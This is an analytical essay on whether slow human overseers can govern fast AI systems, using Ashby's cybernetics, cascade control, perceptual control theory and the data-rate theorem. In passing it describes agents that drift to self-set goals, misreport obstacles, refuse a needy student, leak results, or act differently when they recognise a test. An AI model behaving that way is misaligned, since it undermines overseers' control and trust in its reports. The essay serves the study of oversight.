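A person who can't keep up with the disturbances may still decide where x goes by telling the AI which value to hold. Household thermostats work this way. Someone turns the dial twice a day and the thermostat switches the boiler on and off dozens of times, but we still say the person chose the temperature. On this view, the person's small capacity matters much less than it seemed to, because choosing a target takes far fewer bits than holding x there.

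### Ashby's target-setter

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby adds the target-setter, C, to the game between the disturbance D and the regulator R. R must obey C, so in the three-by-three table R now needs a reply for each combination of target and disturbance:

| Target set by C | Reply to 1 | Reply to 2 | Reply to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | β | α | γ |
| b | α | γ | β |
| c | γ | β | α |

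If C sets the target to a, then b, then a, then c, those outcomes occur in that order, whatever moves D makes. Ashby concluded that a perfect regulator gives C complete control over the outcome. He added that C may have no other way to get this control, since without R the effects of D's moves would mix with the effects of C's.

In one of his exercises, C is to vary the outcome at 20 bits a second, while D produces 5 bits a second of disturbance. The plant absorbs part of the disturbance, so if R never changed its move, the outcome would vary at only 2 bits a second. R has to deal only with what the plant lets through, so the link from D to R must carry at least 2 bits a second, and the link from C to R must carry at least 20.

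The link from R to the plant has to reflect both the target and the disturbance. Adding the two figures gives 22 bits a second, which is enough to specify every combination separately. The minimum is 20, because one move can sometimes serve several combinations. In the table above, β is the right reply to disturbance 1 when the target is a, to 2 when it is c, and to 3 when it is b. R therefore needs only three moves to cover all nine combinations.

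With the person as C and the AI as R, the proportions are reversed. Up to 300 bits a second of disturbance can reach the AI without passing through the person, and the link from the person to the AI has to carry only changes of target. Someone who picks one of a thousand targets once a minute uses about 0.17 of the roughly 10 bits a second that a person has. The person's capacity still limits how quickly x can follow the person's wishes, and someone with 10 bits a second could not serve as Ashby's C, a role that requires 20.

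### A slow loop around a fast one

Engineers call it cascade control when a slow outer loop sets the target of a fast inner loop. A small model shows how it works. Let x′ be the rate at which x changes, d the disturbance, u the AI's push, s the AI's target and r the value that the person wants. Then

x′ = u + d

u = 100(s − x)

s′ = 1(r − x).

The AI pushes x towards s with a gain of 100. The person acts only on s, lowering it for as long as x is too high.

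The loop can come to rest only when the person stops moving s, which happens only when x equals r, so x settles at the person's value. The AI's push must then cancel the disturbance, which happens when s = r − d/100.

Suppose x is resting at r when a steady push of 50 units a second begins. The AI responds almost at once. After about a twentieth of a second, x reaches its greatest distance from r, 0.48, and the person then brings it back by gradually lowering s. One second after the push began, x is 0.19 away, and after three seconds it is 0.02 away.

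A person working alone with u = 1(r − x) would do much worse, because x would have to be 50 units off before the person pushed back hard enough. That comparison is a little unfair, since the person in the cascade keeps adjusting for as long as the error lasts. Suppose someone did the same without the AI, building up the push as fast as possible without making x overshoot r. They would eventually return x to r, but only after x had strayed by about 37 units.

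| Arrangement | Furthest x strays from r | Where x ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, fixed gain of 1 | 50 | 50 off |
| Person alone, building up the push | 37 | at r |
| AI alone, with its target fixed at r | 0.5 | 0.5 off |
| AI regulates, person sets its target | 0.48 | at r |
| Person regulates, AI sets the person's target | 4.6 | at r, after about fifteen swings |

The last row swaps the two speeds, so that u = 1(s − x) and s′ = 100(r − x). The AI now changes the target much faster than the person can bring x to it. By the time x returns to r, the AI has moved s far past r, so x overshoots. Each swing takes about 0.63 seconds and is about 27 per cent smaller than the one before. Even so, x stays closer to r than it would with the person alone.

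The difference between the last two rows comes from the ratio of the speeds. Write a for the regulator's gain, b for the target-setter's and e for the error x − r. With d and r constant, the equations combine into

e″ + a e′ + ab e = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. Its damping ratio, which measures how quickly the swings die away, is ½√(a/b). At a ratio of 1 or more, there are no swings. With the AI as regulator the ratio is 5, and if the speeds are swapped, it is 0.05. If the two components were equally fast, the ratio would be 0.5, and x would overshoot a new target by 16 per cent of the change. The regulator must be at least four times as fast as the target-setter to avoid overshooting.

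So the AI's greater speed, which the capacity argument counts against the person, is what allows a slow person to govern x smoothly. (The model assumes that both of them watch and act continuously. Any delay in the person's response would force the person to adjust s more gently.)

A target-setter who watches the outcome is also a slow regulator of it, with the AI as an amplifier. The AI does nearly all the correcting when gusts come and go within a fraction of a second, but the person ends up deciding the correction when a push lasts. At rest, s is half a unit below r, and the AI turns that half unit into a push of 50. Ashby describes a compressed-air crane in which a force of one pound on a lever can raise a thousand pounds through the same distance. The operator supplies hardly any of the power but decides how high the load goes.

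### Supervisory control

The engineer Thomas Sheridan described a similar arrangement, which he called supervisory control, for people who oversee autopilots and industrial robots. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies his framework to AI coding agents and sets out its five stages: the supervisor plans what the machine should do, teaches it the plan, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Intervening can lead straight back to teaching, as when a developer rewrites an instruction halfway through a task, or, in a longer loop, through learning to the next plan.

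Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe the same change in aviation, where autopilots and fly-by-wire systems turned pilots from direct operators into people who adjust parameters and set boundaries. They want people to define the goals of AI systems and keep final authority over crucial choices, such as those of surgical robots and autonomous weapons. People can set goals in advance and without time pressure, but someone who must approve each crucial choice has to decide as fast as the choices arise, so the bottleneck of 10 bits a second applies again.

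Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, mainly emphasize setting goals and limits beforehand. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she approved every message, but she would notice some kinds of harm too late if she looked only at overall patterns. Baum and colleagues propose that she write what they call a normative agenda, which states the rules, constraints and values the agent must follow and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects the agent's logs and reasons, and revises the agenda.

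In the model, the agenda corresponds to s, and her inspection is the comparison between r and x. Baum and colleagues argue that of Sheridan's five functions, monitoring suffers most from automation. People's attention drifts and they get used to anomalies, and the more closely they watch, the less autonomy they leave the agent. Baum and colleagues keep monitoring and intervention, but they use the agenda to specify in advance when a person should step in.

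This is a philosophical account, so it doesn't establish that agendas work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of software developers, offers some evidence that people work in roughly this way. The developers began controlling their agents before they wrote a prompt. They revised plans with the agents and suggested solutions to steer them away from pitfalls. But they also monitored the agents in real time and reviewed the results, so the study isn't evidence that a good target makes monitoring unnecessary.

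*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) addresses the separate question of how much supervision is worthwhile. It models a supervisor who chooses how much effort to put into checking and how readily to switch between directing the work and letting the AI run. Incidents can happen even while the person is directing, because the AI's suggestions still go into the work.

### Whether a small regulator can build a larger one

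A component can govern by setting a target only if a regulator capable of meeting it already exists. In the last two chapters of his book, which he called somewhat speculative, Ashby asked whether a regulator of small capacity could build a more capable one. Without a more capable regulator, an economist or ecologist facing a system much larger than one person can handle may only be able to choose which part of the job to do.

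Many disturbances repeat, however, so a person can either answer each one or build a machine that answers them all. Building the machine also takes bits, because the builder must select one design from all the possible ones. Ashby supposed that a water bath needs its temperature corrected 100 times a day and that each correction is a choice between raising and lowering it, which comes to 36,500 bits a year. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat amplifies that selection about 36 times in a year. The figure of 1,000 bits is invented, and the amplification depends on how long the thermostat lasts. The thermostat would break even after ten days and reach an amplification of 365 times after ten years.

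The law of requisite variety still holds, because the extra bits come from somewhere else. Ashby imagined twenty men who have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They can't do it by working the controls themselves, but they may manage it as mechanics who maintain air conditioners. Each conditioner senses its own room, so information about the room never has to pass through a mechanic. Ashby called this supplementation, and compared it to a boy who can lift heavy weights because his father is willing to lift them for him.

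He therefore claimed that a regulator can build another with more capacity than its own. Under the law, a regulator cannot magnify its capacity directly, but it can supplement it. He then asked whether people could build a regulator of much more than human capacity to deal with the ills of society.

Slowness is also less of an obstacle to selecting a design than one might expect. Ashby imagined searching for one particular atom among the roughly 10^73 in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number would not fit across his page, but asking each second which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one would take just over four minutes. A person might likewise select one target from an enormous set, but only if the options fall into groups that the person can accept or reject as a whole.

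The larger regulator may still not hold the target its builder wanted. Ashby remarked that when one regulator makes another, the two have different goals. A mechanic aims at a working air conditioner, while the air conditioner keeps a room at 20 degrees, and the occupants are comfortable only if someone chose the right machine and the right setting. In another of his examples, a man whose mains voltage fluctuates hundreds of times a second fixes this by picking a stabiliser from a catalogue that also lists a television set and a frequency changer. Choosing one item from three takes only 1.58 bits, but he has to know which item will steady the voltage, and the manufacturer must have labelled it correctly.

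*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) makes amplification a requirement for companies that use AI agents. It treats a person's intent as the set point of each agent. The human overseers' variety, multiplied by the gain from tools that extend it, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. If a team could respond to 200 different situations an hour and its agents produced 20,000, the tools would have to multiply the team's capacity by at least 100.

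That requirement is probably too strong. When an agent correctly cancels a disturbance, it adds to the variety of behaviour but leaves the overseers nothing to correct. They need only enough variety to handle what the agents and the plant leave uncorrected. The multiplication also hides the supplementation, since the tools that provide the gain are regulators too, and each needs the right target. Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 publicly documented deployments on their own five-level maturity scale, and all 35 fell in the lowest band. Companies may have safeguards they have not described publicly, but the result suggests that this kind of oversight is still proposed more often than it is used.

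### The limbic system and the cortex

Some supporters of brain implants cite the brain as an example of a less capable part directing a more capable one. The limbic system, a loose name for a group of structures involved in emotion and drives, produces wants such as hunger. The cortex, which does most of the planning, finds ways to satisfy them. Musk and the writer Tim Urban, who made the case in a 2017 post about Neuralink, suggest that an AI could become a further layer that serves the person as the cortex serves the limbic system.

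Ashby had a related idea about how brains develop. He proposed that a mammal's genes build some basic regulators present at birth, and that these act on the cerebral cortex to develop a much larger regulator, with the environment supplying the rest of the design. His proposal concerns how the larger regulator develops and doesn't address which part sets the targets in an adult.

niplav calls the comparison leaky, because the limbic system is not best modelled as a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with different goals. As worded, this puts the AI in the place of the limbic system, whereas the analogy puts it in the place of the cortex. The objection also works with the roles exchanged. The cortex is not a separate and cleverer agent that has goals of its own and happens to obey, so its cooperation tells us little about whether such an agent would.

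Neuroscience mostly supports niplav. Connections between the cortex and the limbic structures run in both directions, and parts of the frontal cortex help weigh options and calm emotional reactions. The cortex therefore helps set the targets as well as reach them. Neuroscientists don't agree on which structures belong to the limbic system, and niplav cites Hayden and Niv (2021) for the possibility that human values have no single location in the brain. The cortex and the limbic system also live or die together, which need not be true of a person and an AI.

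Even if the analogy holds, it is only partly reassuring. Hungry people do plan meals, but people also fast, diet and take vows of celibacy. Natural selection presumably favoured sexual desire because it led to children, and people now use contraceptives to satisfy the desire without having any. Here a slow process produced a far more capable regulator, which then stopped producing the result it had been selected for. The brain is decent evidence that a simple drive can strongly influence a sophisticated planner for a long time, but not that the influence will keep its original effect.

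### What the view requires

Ashby could stipulate that R must obey C, but in a real loop the AI has to accept the target, and the boy's father has to stay willing to lift. If the AI in the model ignored s and held x at 5 while the person wanted 0, the person would keep lowering s indefinitely without changing x.

An agent can also lose its target without rejecting it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* describes how an AI agent's original task can influence the agent less and less as intermediate results and error messages pile up, until the agent is working towards something else. The paper proposes a fast loop that keeps restating the task and checking progress against it, and a slow loop that revises the goal when the agent persistently fails to meet it. The slow loop might refer the matter to a human overseer, but it might also reformulate the goal by itself, in which case the agent sets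 its own target.

The person must also be able to sense the outcome. Suppose the person reads x from the AI's display, which shows x 2 units too low. The person will adjust s until the display shows r, which leaves x at r + 2. A person with their own accurate gauge would bring x to r even if the AI's sensor had the same fault, because s would settle 2 units lower.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* discusses a similar fault in a recorded session. A coding agent reported that the authenticated setup for npm, a tool that installs software packages, was missing. The agent had already inspected source code in which this setup appeared just before the installation command. A supervisor who relied on the agent's report would have tried to fix a problem that did not exist.

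Finally, the target has to express what the person wants. In the model, the target is a single number. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that responds perfectly to every reason to slow down, merge or give way, yet fails to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. A manager delegating to a coworker can rely on shared training and ask whether the coworker sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that neither is reliable with an AI agent, so the person has to write such reasons down beforehand.

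People can only put in an agenda what they think of. An agent told to decline low-priority requests might turn away a student who badly needed help, because no one had written in the agenda that students in trouble come first. The head of the research group could find the refusal in the logs and change the agenda before the next request arrived. That would prevent similar refusals, but if the agent had instead sent unpublished results to a journalist, changing the agenda would not undo the disclosure.

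## The view that the regulator must be found by disturbing the loop

Both views so far assume that a loop contains a regulator and perhaps a separate target-setter. A sceptic can question this, because every component in the loop both influences the others and responds to them. The AI's push changes x, x changes what the person does, and what the person does changes the AI's push. Calling one component the regulator may reflect only where the observer started tracing the loop.

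### Every part has a veto

Some of the best support for the sceptic comes from Ashby, who accepted that the boundaries between disturbance, plant and regulator may need redrawing. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes an incubator in which a gas flame warms the air, the air warms a capsule, and the capsule swells and turns down the flame. Ashby remarked that the distinctions between plant and regulator here are somewhat arbitrary. One could count the capsule's temperature as the last part of the plant or the first part of the regulator without changing how the incubator works.

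Ashby said that one part dominates another if the first affects the second but the second does not affect the first. In a feedback loop each part affects the other, so neither dominates in this sense.

He also proved that a whole made of two such parts can be at rest only if each part is at rest in the conditions the other provides. The state of the whole consists of the states of its two parts, so if the whole stays the same, both parts do. If one part stops while the other is still moving, the movement changes the first part's conditions and will probably start it moving again. Ashby described each part as having a power of veto over the resting states of the whole.

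His homeostat, a machine he built in 1948, uses the veto to regulate. One half is four magnetic needles that act on one another and may come to rest at the centre or the ends of their range. The other half is a relay and four switches with 25 positions each, which change how the needles interact. When someone disturbs the machine, the switches step through up to 390,625 combinations, and the relay lets them stop only when the needles are stable near the centre.

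Each half can veto the other's resting states, but with different results. The switches can stop in any position as long as the needles are central. The needles could rest in several places, but the switches veto all except the central one. After each disturbance, the needles therefore return to the centre, while the switches may stop in a new position. This lets an observer tell the halves apart by their behaviour, even though Ashby's theorem applies equally to both.

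Likewise, in the cascade of person and AI, either one can keep the loop from settling. The person can do so by continuing to move the AI's target s, and the AI by pushing harder or more weakly than the disturbance. But the person stops moving s only when x equals r, the value the person wants, while the AI's condition for rest sets only the gap between s and x, which doesn't determine x on its own.

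### No part has unilateral control

The anthropologist Bateson (1972) claimed in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* that no part of a self-correcting system can have unilateral control over the rest. He thought "governor" was a misleading name for the device that steadies a steam engine's speed. The governor senses the difference between the actual speed and a preferred one and adjusts the fuel supply or a brake. Its behaviour therefore depends on the rest of the engine and, after a delay, on its own earlier behaviour. Whether the engine's speed settles, oscillates or runs away depends on how strongly each part acts on the next and how long a change takes to travel round the circuit, and the governor controls neither.

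Bateson held that the same limits apply to a human governor in a social system. He also described a computer as only an arc of a larger circuit, which always includes a person and an environment.

These remarks come from an essay on alcoholism, in which Bateson argued that believing in unilateral control does harm. The sober alcoholic tries to command himself not to drink, and his friends encourage him. But the part that gives the order belongs to the same system as the drinking, and the order fails. Bateson compared the panic that follows to that of a driver who presses the brake and finds the car going faster.

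A related idea, "reciprocal control", is that a person and a machine would regulate each other. In the Queen's Dilemma, a chess thought experiment in which a person may move only the queen, the person controls the AI partner by setting its policy, and the partner controls the person by boxing in the queen. The idea was offered as something to explore and hasn't been worked out as a theory.

The parts of the loop have different roles, although Bateson was right that a governor can't hold the speed steady regardless of what the rest of the engine does. It would fail if the boiler were cold, for example. His own description includes a preferred speed. Raising that setting makes the engine run faster, but putting a heavier load on the engine hardly changes its speed, because the same circuit cancels most of the load's effect.

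### Powers's loop

Perceptual control theory bases a method on that difference. William Powers and his colleagues began developing the theory from control engineering in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the theory, organisms act to keep what they perceive near an internal target, called a reference value.

Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, draws a loop with three signals inside the organism: a perceptual signal, a reference signal, and an error signal, which is the difference between them. The error drives an output, the output acts on some quantity in the environment, and the organism perceives that quantity again. A disturbance acts on the same quantity from outside. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, use a shower as an example. The perception is how warm the water feels, the reference is how warm the person wants it, and the output is a turn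 of the tap. The disturbance is someone else in the building running a hot bath.

The theory also has a rule for where to draw the boundary between system and environment, which Ashby left open. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken's diagram puts only the nervous system inside the boundary, so even the organism's muscles belong to the environment. By the same rule, the AI and the person are each part of the other's environment. A loop that contains both therefore needs two diagrams, each with its own reference.

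If the hot water loses pressure, the bather can keep the temperature constant only by moving the tap. In general, the output has to vary as much as the disturbance does, or the perception will vary instead. A rival account of skill treats practice as routinisation and so predicts that experts' actions become more uniform. *Skilled motor control implies a low entropy of states* (2021) compared the two accounts by having people control inverted pendulums of different lengths. When people performed better, the pendulum's states varied less and their actions varied more, as perceptual control theory predicts. The result also fits Ashby's law, although varied actions help only if they depend on what the pendulum is doing.

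An apparent response to a stimulus may be a correction of this kind. *Living Control Systems*, a paper on honey bees, gives the knee jerk as an example. The doctor's hammer stretches the thigh muscle, the muscle contracts to undo the stretch, and the kick is a side effect.

Powers also arranged these loops in a hierarchy, in which the output of a higher loop sets the reference of a lower one, as in cascade control. To follow an experimenter's instructions, a person may need to keep a knot over a dot, and to do that they may need to pull on a rubber band with a certain force. Each goal serves the one above it, and the person can change how hard they pull while still trying to keep the knot over the dot.

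### Why watching is not enough

Looking for correlations in a recording of everything can fail badly as a way to find the regulator, as *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows. In Kennaway's simulation, a quantity P is the sum of the regulator's output O and a disturbance D, and the target for P is 0. The regulator changes O at a rate of 100 times the error, while D drifts at random for 1,000 seconds.

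| Pair | Does either act directly on the other? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and quantity | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and quantity | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |

With signals this smooth, Kennaway counts anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. Variables with a direct causal link between them are therefore uncorrelated, while those without one are correlated. The first row shows no correlation because the regulator changes O in proportion to the error, so with the target at 0, P is proportional to the rate at which O changes. Over a long enough time, a smoothly varying quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change.

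The person in the cascade is in the same position as Kennaway's regulator, because the person moves s at a rate of r − x. If r stays fixed, a long record of s and x will show almost no correlation, even though the person watches nothing but x. The same record will show a correlation near −1 between s and any slowly drifting disturbance, which the person may have no means of sensing. An analyst who relied on these correlations would wrongly conclude that the person ignores x and responds to the disturbance.

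### The test for the controlled variable

The theory proposes interfering with the loop instead. *Living Control Systems* states that one can identify a controlled variable only by disturbing it. Powers's followers call the procedure the test for the controlled variable, and it goes roughly as follows.

1. Guess which quantity some component is keeping constant.
2. Predict how far a particular disturbance would move that quantity if nothing opposed it.
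3. Apply the disturbance.
4. Compare the result with the prediction. If the quantity moves as far as predicted, the guess was wrong, and the experimenter tries another.
5. If it moves much less, find out which component senses the quantity and whose action opposes the disturbance.

*To Mix or Not To Mix?*, an article on evaluating psychological therapies, describes a cycle of guessing which variable is controlled, disturbing it and guessing again. *Ensoul* (2023), a proposal for self-organising intelligent systems, states the general prediction that a disturbance should affect a controlled variable less than it usually would. The test can be used to choose between similar guesses. For example, a person running to intercept a moving object might be controlling either the speed at which its image moves or the image's acceleration, and the evidence that *Ensoul* cites favours speed.

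The fourth step can't find a regulator by itself, because the plant may oppose the disturbance. A ball in a bowl, for example, moves less than a ball on a table when someone pushes it. Kennaway excludes cases like this, and that of a nail holding something in place, by requiring a control system to draw on a source of energy and act. A steady push doesn't reliably distinguish a regulator from such a plant. The ball rests at a new position for as long as the push lasts, while Kennaway's regulator brings the quantity back to its target, but a regulator with a fixed gain also leaves a steady error.

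The fifth step matters because a component that can't sense x, directly or through something else, can't be regulating x by feedback. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* quotes a summary in which the experimenter has to establish what the participant can sense, how the participant can act on it, and what disturbs it.

### Two kangaroos boxing

Willett and colleagues tested how well people can identify a target only by watching. They made a 32-second video of two people at a whiteboard with their pens in opposite loops of a knotted rubber band. The demonstrator, on the right, moved a pen around. The volunteer, on the left, was told to keep the knot over a dot. The demonstrator's movements pulled the knot away, so the volunteer had to make roughly equal and opposite movements, which left a complicated scribble on the board.

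In the first study, about a hundred visitors to university open days watched the video and said what they thought the volunteer had been told to do. None got it right. Many thought the volunteer was drawing something, such as a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing, and others said the volunteer was copying the demonstrator or doing the opposite. In an online study of 203 people who had not seen the demonstration before, 26 (13 per cent) gave the right answer.

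A third study tested whether people had been looking in the wrong place. Of the 40 viewers told to watch the knot, 5 were right, compared with 4 of the 39 told to watch the volunteer's pen.

Willett and colleagues then built a computer model of the volunteer. It had separate control loops for the knot's horizontal and vertical distances from the dot, and its only input was the knot's position. Given the demonstrator's recorded movements, it reproduced the volunteer's scribble with a correlation of 0.98 and a typical error of about 3 per cent of the range of movement. The model fit best when its target was slightly to one side of the dot. The researchers attributed this to parallax, saying that the volunteer saw the knot at an angle and kept it where it looked right. That supports the theory's claim that people control what they perceive, which may differ from what is there.

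The fit is less decisive than it looks, because the model makes the knot's position the sum of the two pens' positions, and a volunteer who deliberately did the opposite of the demonstrator would draw much the same scribble. Willett and colleagues reply that the model mirrors the demonstrator's pen without being able to see it. This shows that mirroring can be a side effect, but they think it was one here because they knew the volunteer's instruction. Someone who did not know the instruction could test this by pulling on the knot with a thread while the demonstrator's pen stayed still. A volunteer trying to keep the knot over the dot would correct the pull, but one trying to mirror the pen would not.

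### Disturbing the person and the AI

An experimenter can treat the person and the AI in the same way. Suppose that x, r and s all start at 0 in the cascade, and that the experimenter makes each of these changes from that starting point:

| Change | What happens to x |
|---|---|
| A steady push of 50 units a second | Strays by 0.48, is 0.19 off after a second, and returns to 0 |
| The person's target r becomes 5 | Reaches 3.2 after a second and 4.8 after three, and settles at 5 |
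| The experimenter moves the AI's target s to 5 | Jumps to 4.8, falls to 1.9 after a second, and returns to 0 |
| The same push, with the AI's reading of x stuck at 0 | Swings 5 units either side of 0 without settling |
| The same push, with the person looking away | Settles 0.5 from 0 |
| The experimenter moves s to 5 while the person looks away | Goes to 5 and stays there |

Without opposition, the push would have carried x 50 units in the first second. x was only 0.19 units from 0, so something is regulating it. Blocking each component's view of x shows which one does most of the regulating. When the AI can't read x, x strays about ten times as far as before and never settles. When the person looks away, x stays almost as close to 0 as it did with both watching. The AI is therefore the regulator, at least for sudden pushes.

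Blocking the senses also makes a more familiar test usable. To find out whether one variable affects another, Ashby would change the first and hold everything else fixed. In a working loop the other variables don't stay fixed, because the regulator responds to the change and undoes it. A component that can't sense x can't counteract the change.

Changing the two targets gives a different result. When the person's target is changed to 5, x follows it and stays there, but when the AI's target is changed to 5, x follows it only until the person has moved s back. The last row confirms that the person moves s back, since the change to s lasts when the person isn't looking. The person's target therefore fixes the value of x.

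The AI cancels the disturbances, and the person's reference determines where x ends up. Either can therefore be identified as the regulator, depending on the intervention. A sceptic who concludes that the loop has no privileged regulator is right only in the sense that no component is privileged under every intervention.

Even the first answer depends on how long after the push one looks, because the person gradually comes to decide the size of a lasting correction. The AI pushes back with 50 units against the push of 50. About 2 of those units come from the person having lowered s a twentieth of a second after the push begins, and about 32 do after a second.

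If x had stayed at 0 when the person's target went to 5, the person would not actually have been setting the loop's target. An AI that ignored s and kept its own target of 0 would have resisted the push about equally well, so someone had to change r to tell the two cases apart.

Asking a person to aim at a different value is easy, but an AI's target may be harder to access. *Ensoul* notes that the standard test identifies what a system is controlling during one task, but not what else it could control, how to change its reference, or what would make it switch to another variable. *Ensoul* suggests these questions might need further tests, which it names but does not supply.

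### Criticisms and replies

One criticism is that perceptual control theory is only control engineering under another name. *PCT and Beyond* (2016) concedes that negative feedback is everywhere in robotics, but replies that engineers mostly concentrate on a single loop and on modelling the machine they want to control, that they use hierarchies much less often, and that they think in terms of required behaviour instead of perception. The reply is fair up to a point, though cascade control, long familiar in industry, is itself a hierarchy. The theory mainly adds a different problem. A psychologist has to discover the target of a regulator that already exists, whereas an engineer usually builds a regulator for a known target.

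Some of the argument has been about the words "input" and "output". Engineers often call a loop's target its input and the quantity the loop holds steady its output. Powers complained that behavioural scientists naturally take these words to mean sensory input and behavioural output. The diagram then seems to show a stimulus producing a response, which the theory rejects.

Another common objection is that feedback acts too late. People catch themselves before they fall and put on a coat before they are cold, and Ashby proved that a regulator working only from the present error can't be perfect. A defender can answer that the person who reaches for a coat is controlling some other perception, such as being ready for the weather. The same answer could be given for any behaviour, so it is convincing only if someone disturbs the proposed perception and finds that the person counteracts the disturbance.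 Where nobody has done this, prediction remains at least as good an explanation.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, lists three predictions of the theory: that input and output will show no reliable statistical relationship when a person controls the input, that disturbances will reveal which perception the person controls, and that computer models can match one individual at a real task. Powers published tests with a joystick and a cursor in 1978. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* adds models of people catching fly balls and of how nurses' work schedules are chosen. It reports that models can reliably tell individuals apart in simple motor tasks, but leaves open how they could handle something as complicated as change during psychotherapy. Supervising an AI agent is probably closer to psychotherapy than to following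 a cursor, since the person's target may be hard to state and may shift during the test.

The test also has practical limits. The experimenter has to know the plant well enough to predict what an unopposed disturbance would do, and has to assume that the components behave the same way during the test as at other times. An AI that could recognise the test might behave differently. Large disturbances to a reactor or an airliner would be dangerous, so experimenters will usually use small ones. These show which component responds to small errors, but not which would still be holding x once one of them had reached the end of its output range.

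## How slow the target-setter can be before it loses control

The two views about speed disagree over how much capacity a target-setter needs. On one view, governing takes nearly as much capacity as regulating, because someone who can't follow what is happening to x can't sensibly say where it should go. On the other, it takes far less, because a person can set a target and leave it alone for hours. Liu and Xu accept part of each view. They hold that autonomous systems act faster than people can react, so people can't supervise them directly but must still keep ultimate authority. Whether people can keep that authority depends on how fast an error grows when nobody corrects it.

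### The data-rate theorem

In some plants, which engineers call unstable, an error grows faster the larger it gets. A broomstick balanced on someone's palm, for example, falls faster the further it leans. Near the balance point, the error doubles at regular intervals, so we can measure its growth rate in doublings per second.

Suppose a regulator knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval one unit wide. After one doubling the interval is two units wide. Pushing doesn't help with this, because a push moves the whole interval without narrowing it. One bit of information, saying which half contains x, brings the width back to one unit. If the error doubles n times a second and the regulator's channel carries C bits a second, then after t seconds the interval has changed in width by a factor of

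2^((n − C)t).

The error shrinks only if C, the number of bits the channel carries each second, is greater than n, the error's growth rate in base 2. If there are several unstable errors, C must exceed the sum of their growth rates. Under the data-rate theorem, no regulator can stabilise an unstable plant without meeting this condition.

Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, asked how low the data rate can go before no method of coding and control can stabilise the plant. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits them with a version of the theorem for plants under random disturbance, and Tatikonda and Mitter with a more general version for plants without it. These results are for linear plants, where the error grows by the same factor whatever its size.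 In a nonlinear plant, holding x near one point and bringing it back from anywhere are different problems, and the simple sum applies only to the first.

The theorem resembles Ashby's law but adds a second source of variety. In Ashby's game, the variety comes from the disturbance. An unstable plant also produces variety, because it magnifies differences that were at first too small to notice. A stable plant adds none, because its errors shrink on their own.

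If an error doubles 20 times a second, stabilising it requires more than 20 bits a second. A person can supply only about 10, so after one second of their best efforts, the interval would be 2^10, or 1,024, times as wide as at the start. The AI can supply up to 300 bits a second, fifteen times the minimum.

Barely exceeding the minimum isn't enough for good regulation. Suppose new disturbances add one unit to the width of the interval during each doubling time, and the regulator can distinguish N positions with each measurement. The width w then settles where w = 2w/N + 1, so w = N/(N − 2).

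| Positions told apart at each look | Bits a second | Width at which the interval settles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | never settles |
| 3 | 32 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 |
| 8 | 60 | 1.3 |

Part I of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that on a noisy channel, capacity above the growth rate is still necessary but may not be sufficient. If the channel can never guarantee that a message arrives correctly, the probability of a large error falls at best as a power of the error's size, so very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve.

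Lapses of attention have this effect. Suppose an error doubles between checks, each completed check conveys 3 bits, and the person misses three checks in ten at random. The person then conveys an average of 2.1 bits per check, over twice the 1 bit that the theorem requires, and x is usually close to its target. But a run of k missed checks multiplies the squared error by 4^k and has a probability of 0.3^k. Since 4 × 0.3 is more than 1, longer runs contribute more to the average squared error, which therefore has no limit. To keep it finite, the person would have to miss fewer than one check in four, however many bits each completed check conveyed.

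### Delay

A channel's capacity is different from its delay. A terabyte memory card sent by overnight post carries more than 90 million bits a second on average, but none of the data arrives until morning.

Suppose the person's reaction time is 0.2 seconds and the error doubles every 0.05 seconds. The error doubles four times before the first correction, growing to 16 times its original size. If an AI responded within 0.01 seconds instead, the error would grow by at most 15 per cent. Giving the person a wider channel, for example through an implant, would not reduce the factor of 16 unless the implant also shortened the reaction time.

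A fixed delay doesn't raise the number of bits per second that the theorem requires. A regulator with a model of the plant and a record of its own pushes can calculate how x has changed since the last reading. But it can't account for a disturbance it hasn't yet detected, which keeps growing in the meantime.

The error may also grow too large for the regulator's limited output to correct. At 20 doublings a second, an error of 1 unit grows at about 14 units a second. After 0.2 seconds, the error is 16 units and grows at about 222 units a second. A regulator that can exert at most 100 units a second could have stopped the error at the start but can't stop it by then, no matter how much information it receives.

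Balancing sticks gives a rough check on these figures. By the standard equation for a falling rod, the lean of a 1.2-metre broomstick doubles about 5 times a second, and that of a new pencil about 13 times. Most people can learn to balance the broomstick, but hardly anyone can balance the pencil on a fingertip. A capacity of 10 bits a second would explain this, but so would the 0.2-second delay, during which the broomstick's lean doubles and the pencil's grows nearly sixfold. The delay is probably the safer explanation, because the estimate of 10 bits a second may not apply to trained movement.

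### When only the target drifts

Now suppose the AI stabilises the fast error, holding x close to its target s, but s becomes wrong as circumstances change, and the error in s doubles every hour. The error from a mistaken instruction might grow this way if other work keeps building on it. The person then needs to supply a little more than 1 bit an hour, or 0.0003 bits a second, and can supply about 36,000 times that. A reaction time of 0.2 seconds hardly matters, since the error grows by only about 0.004 per cent in that time.

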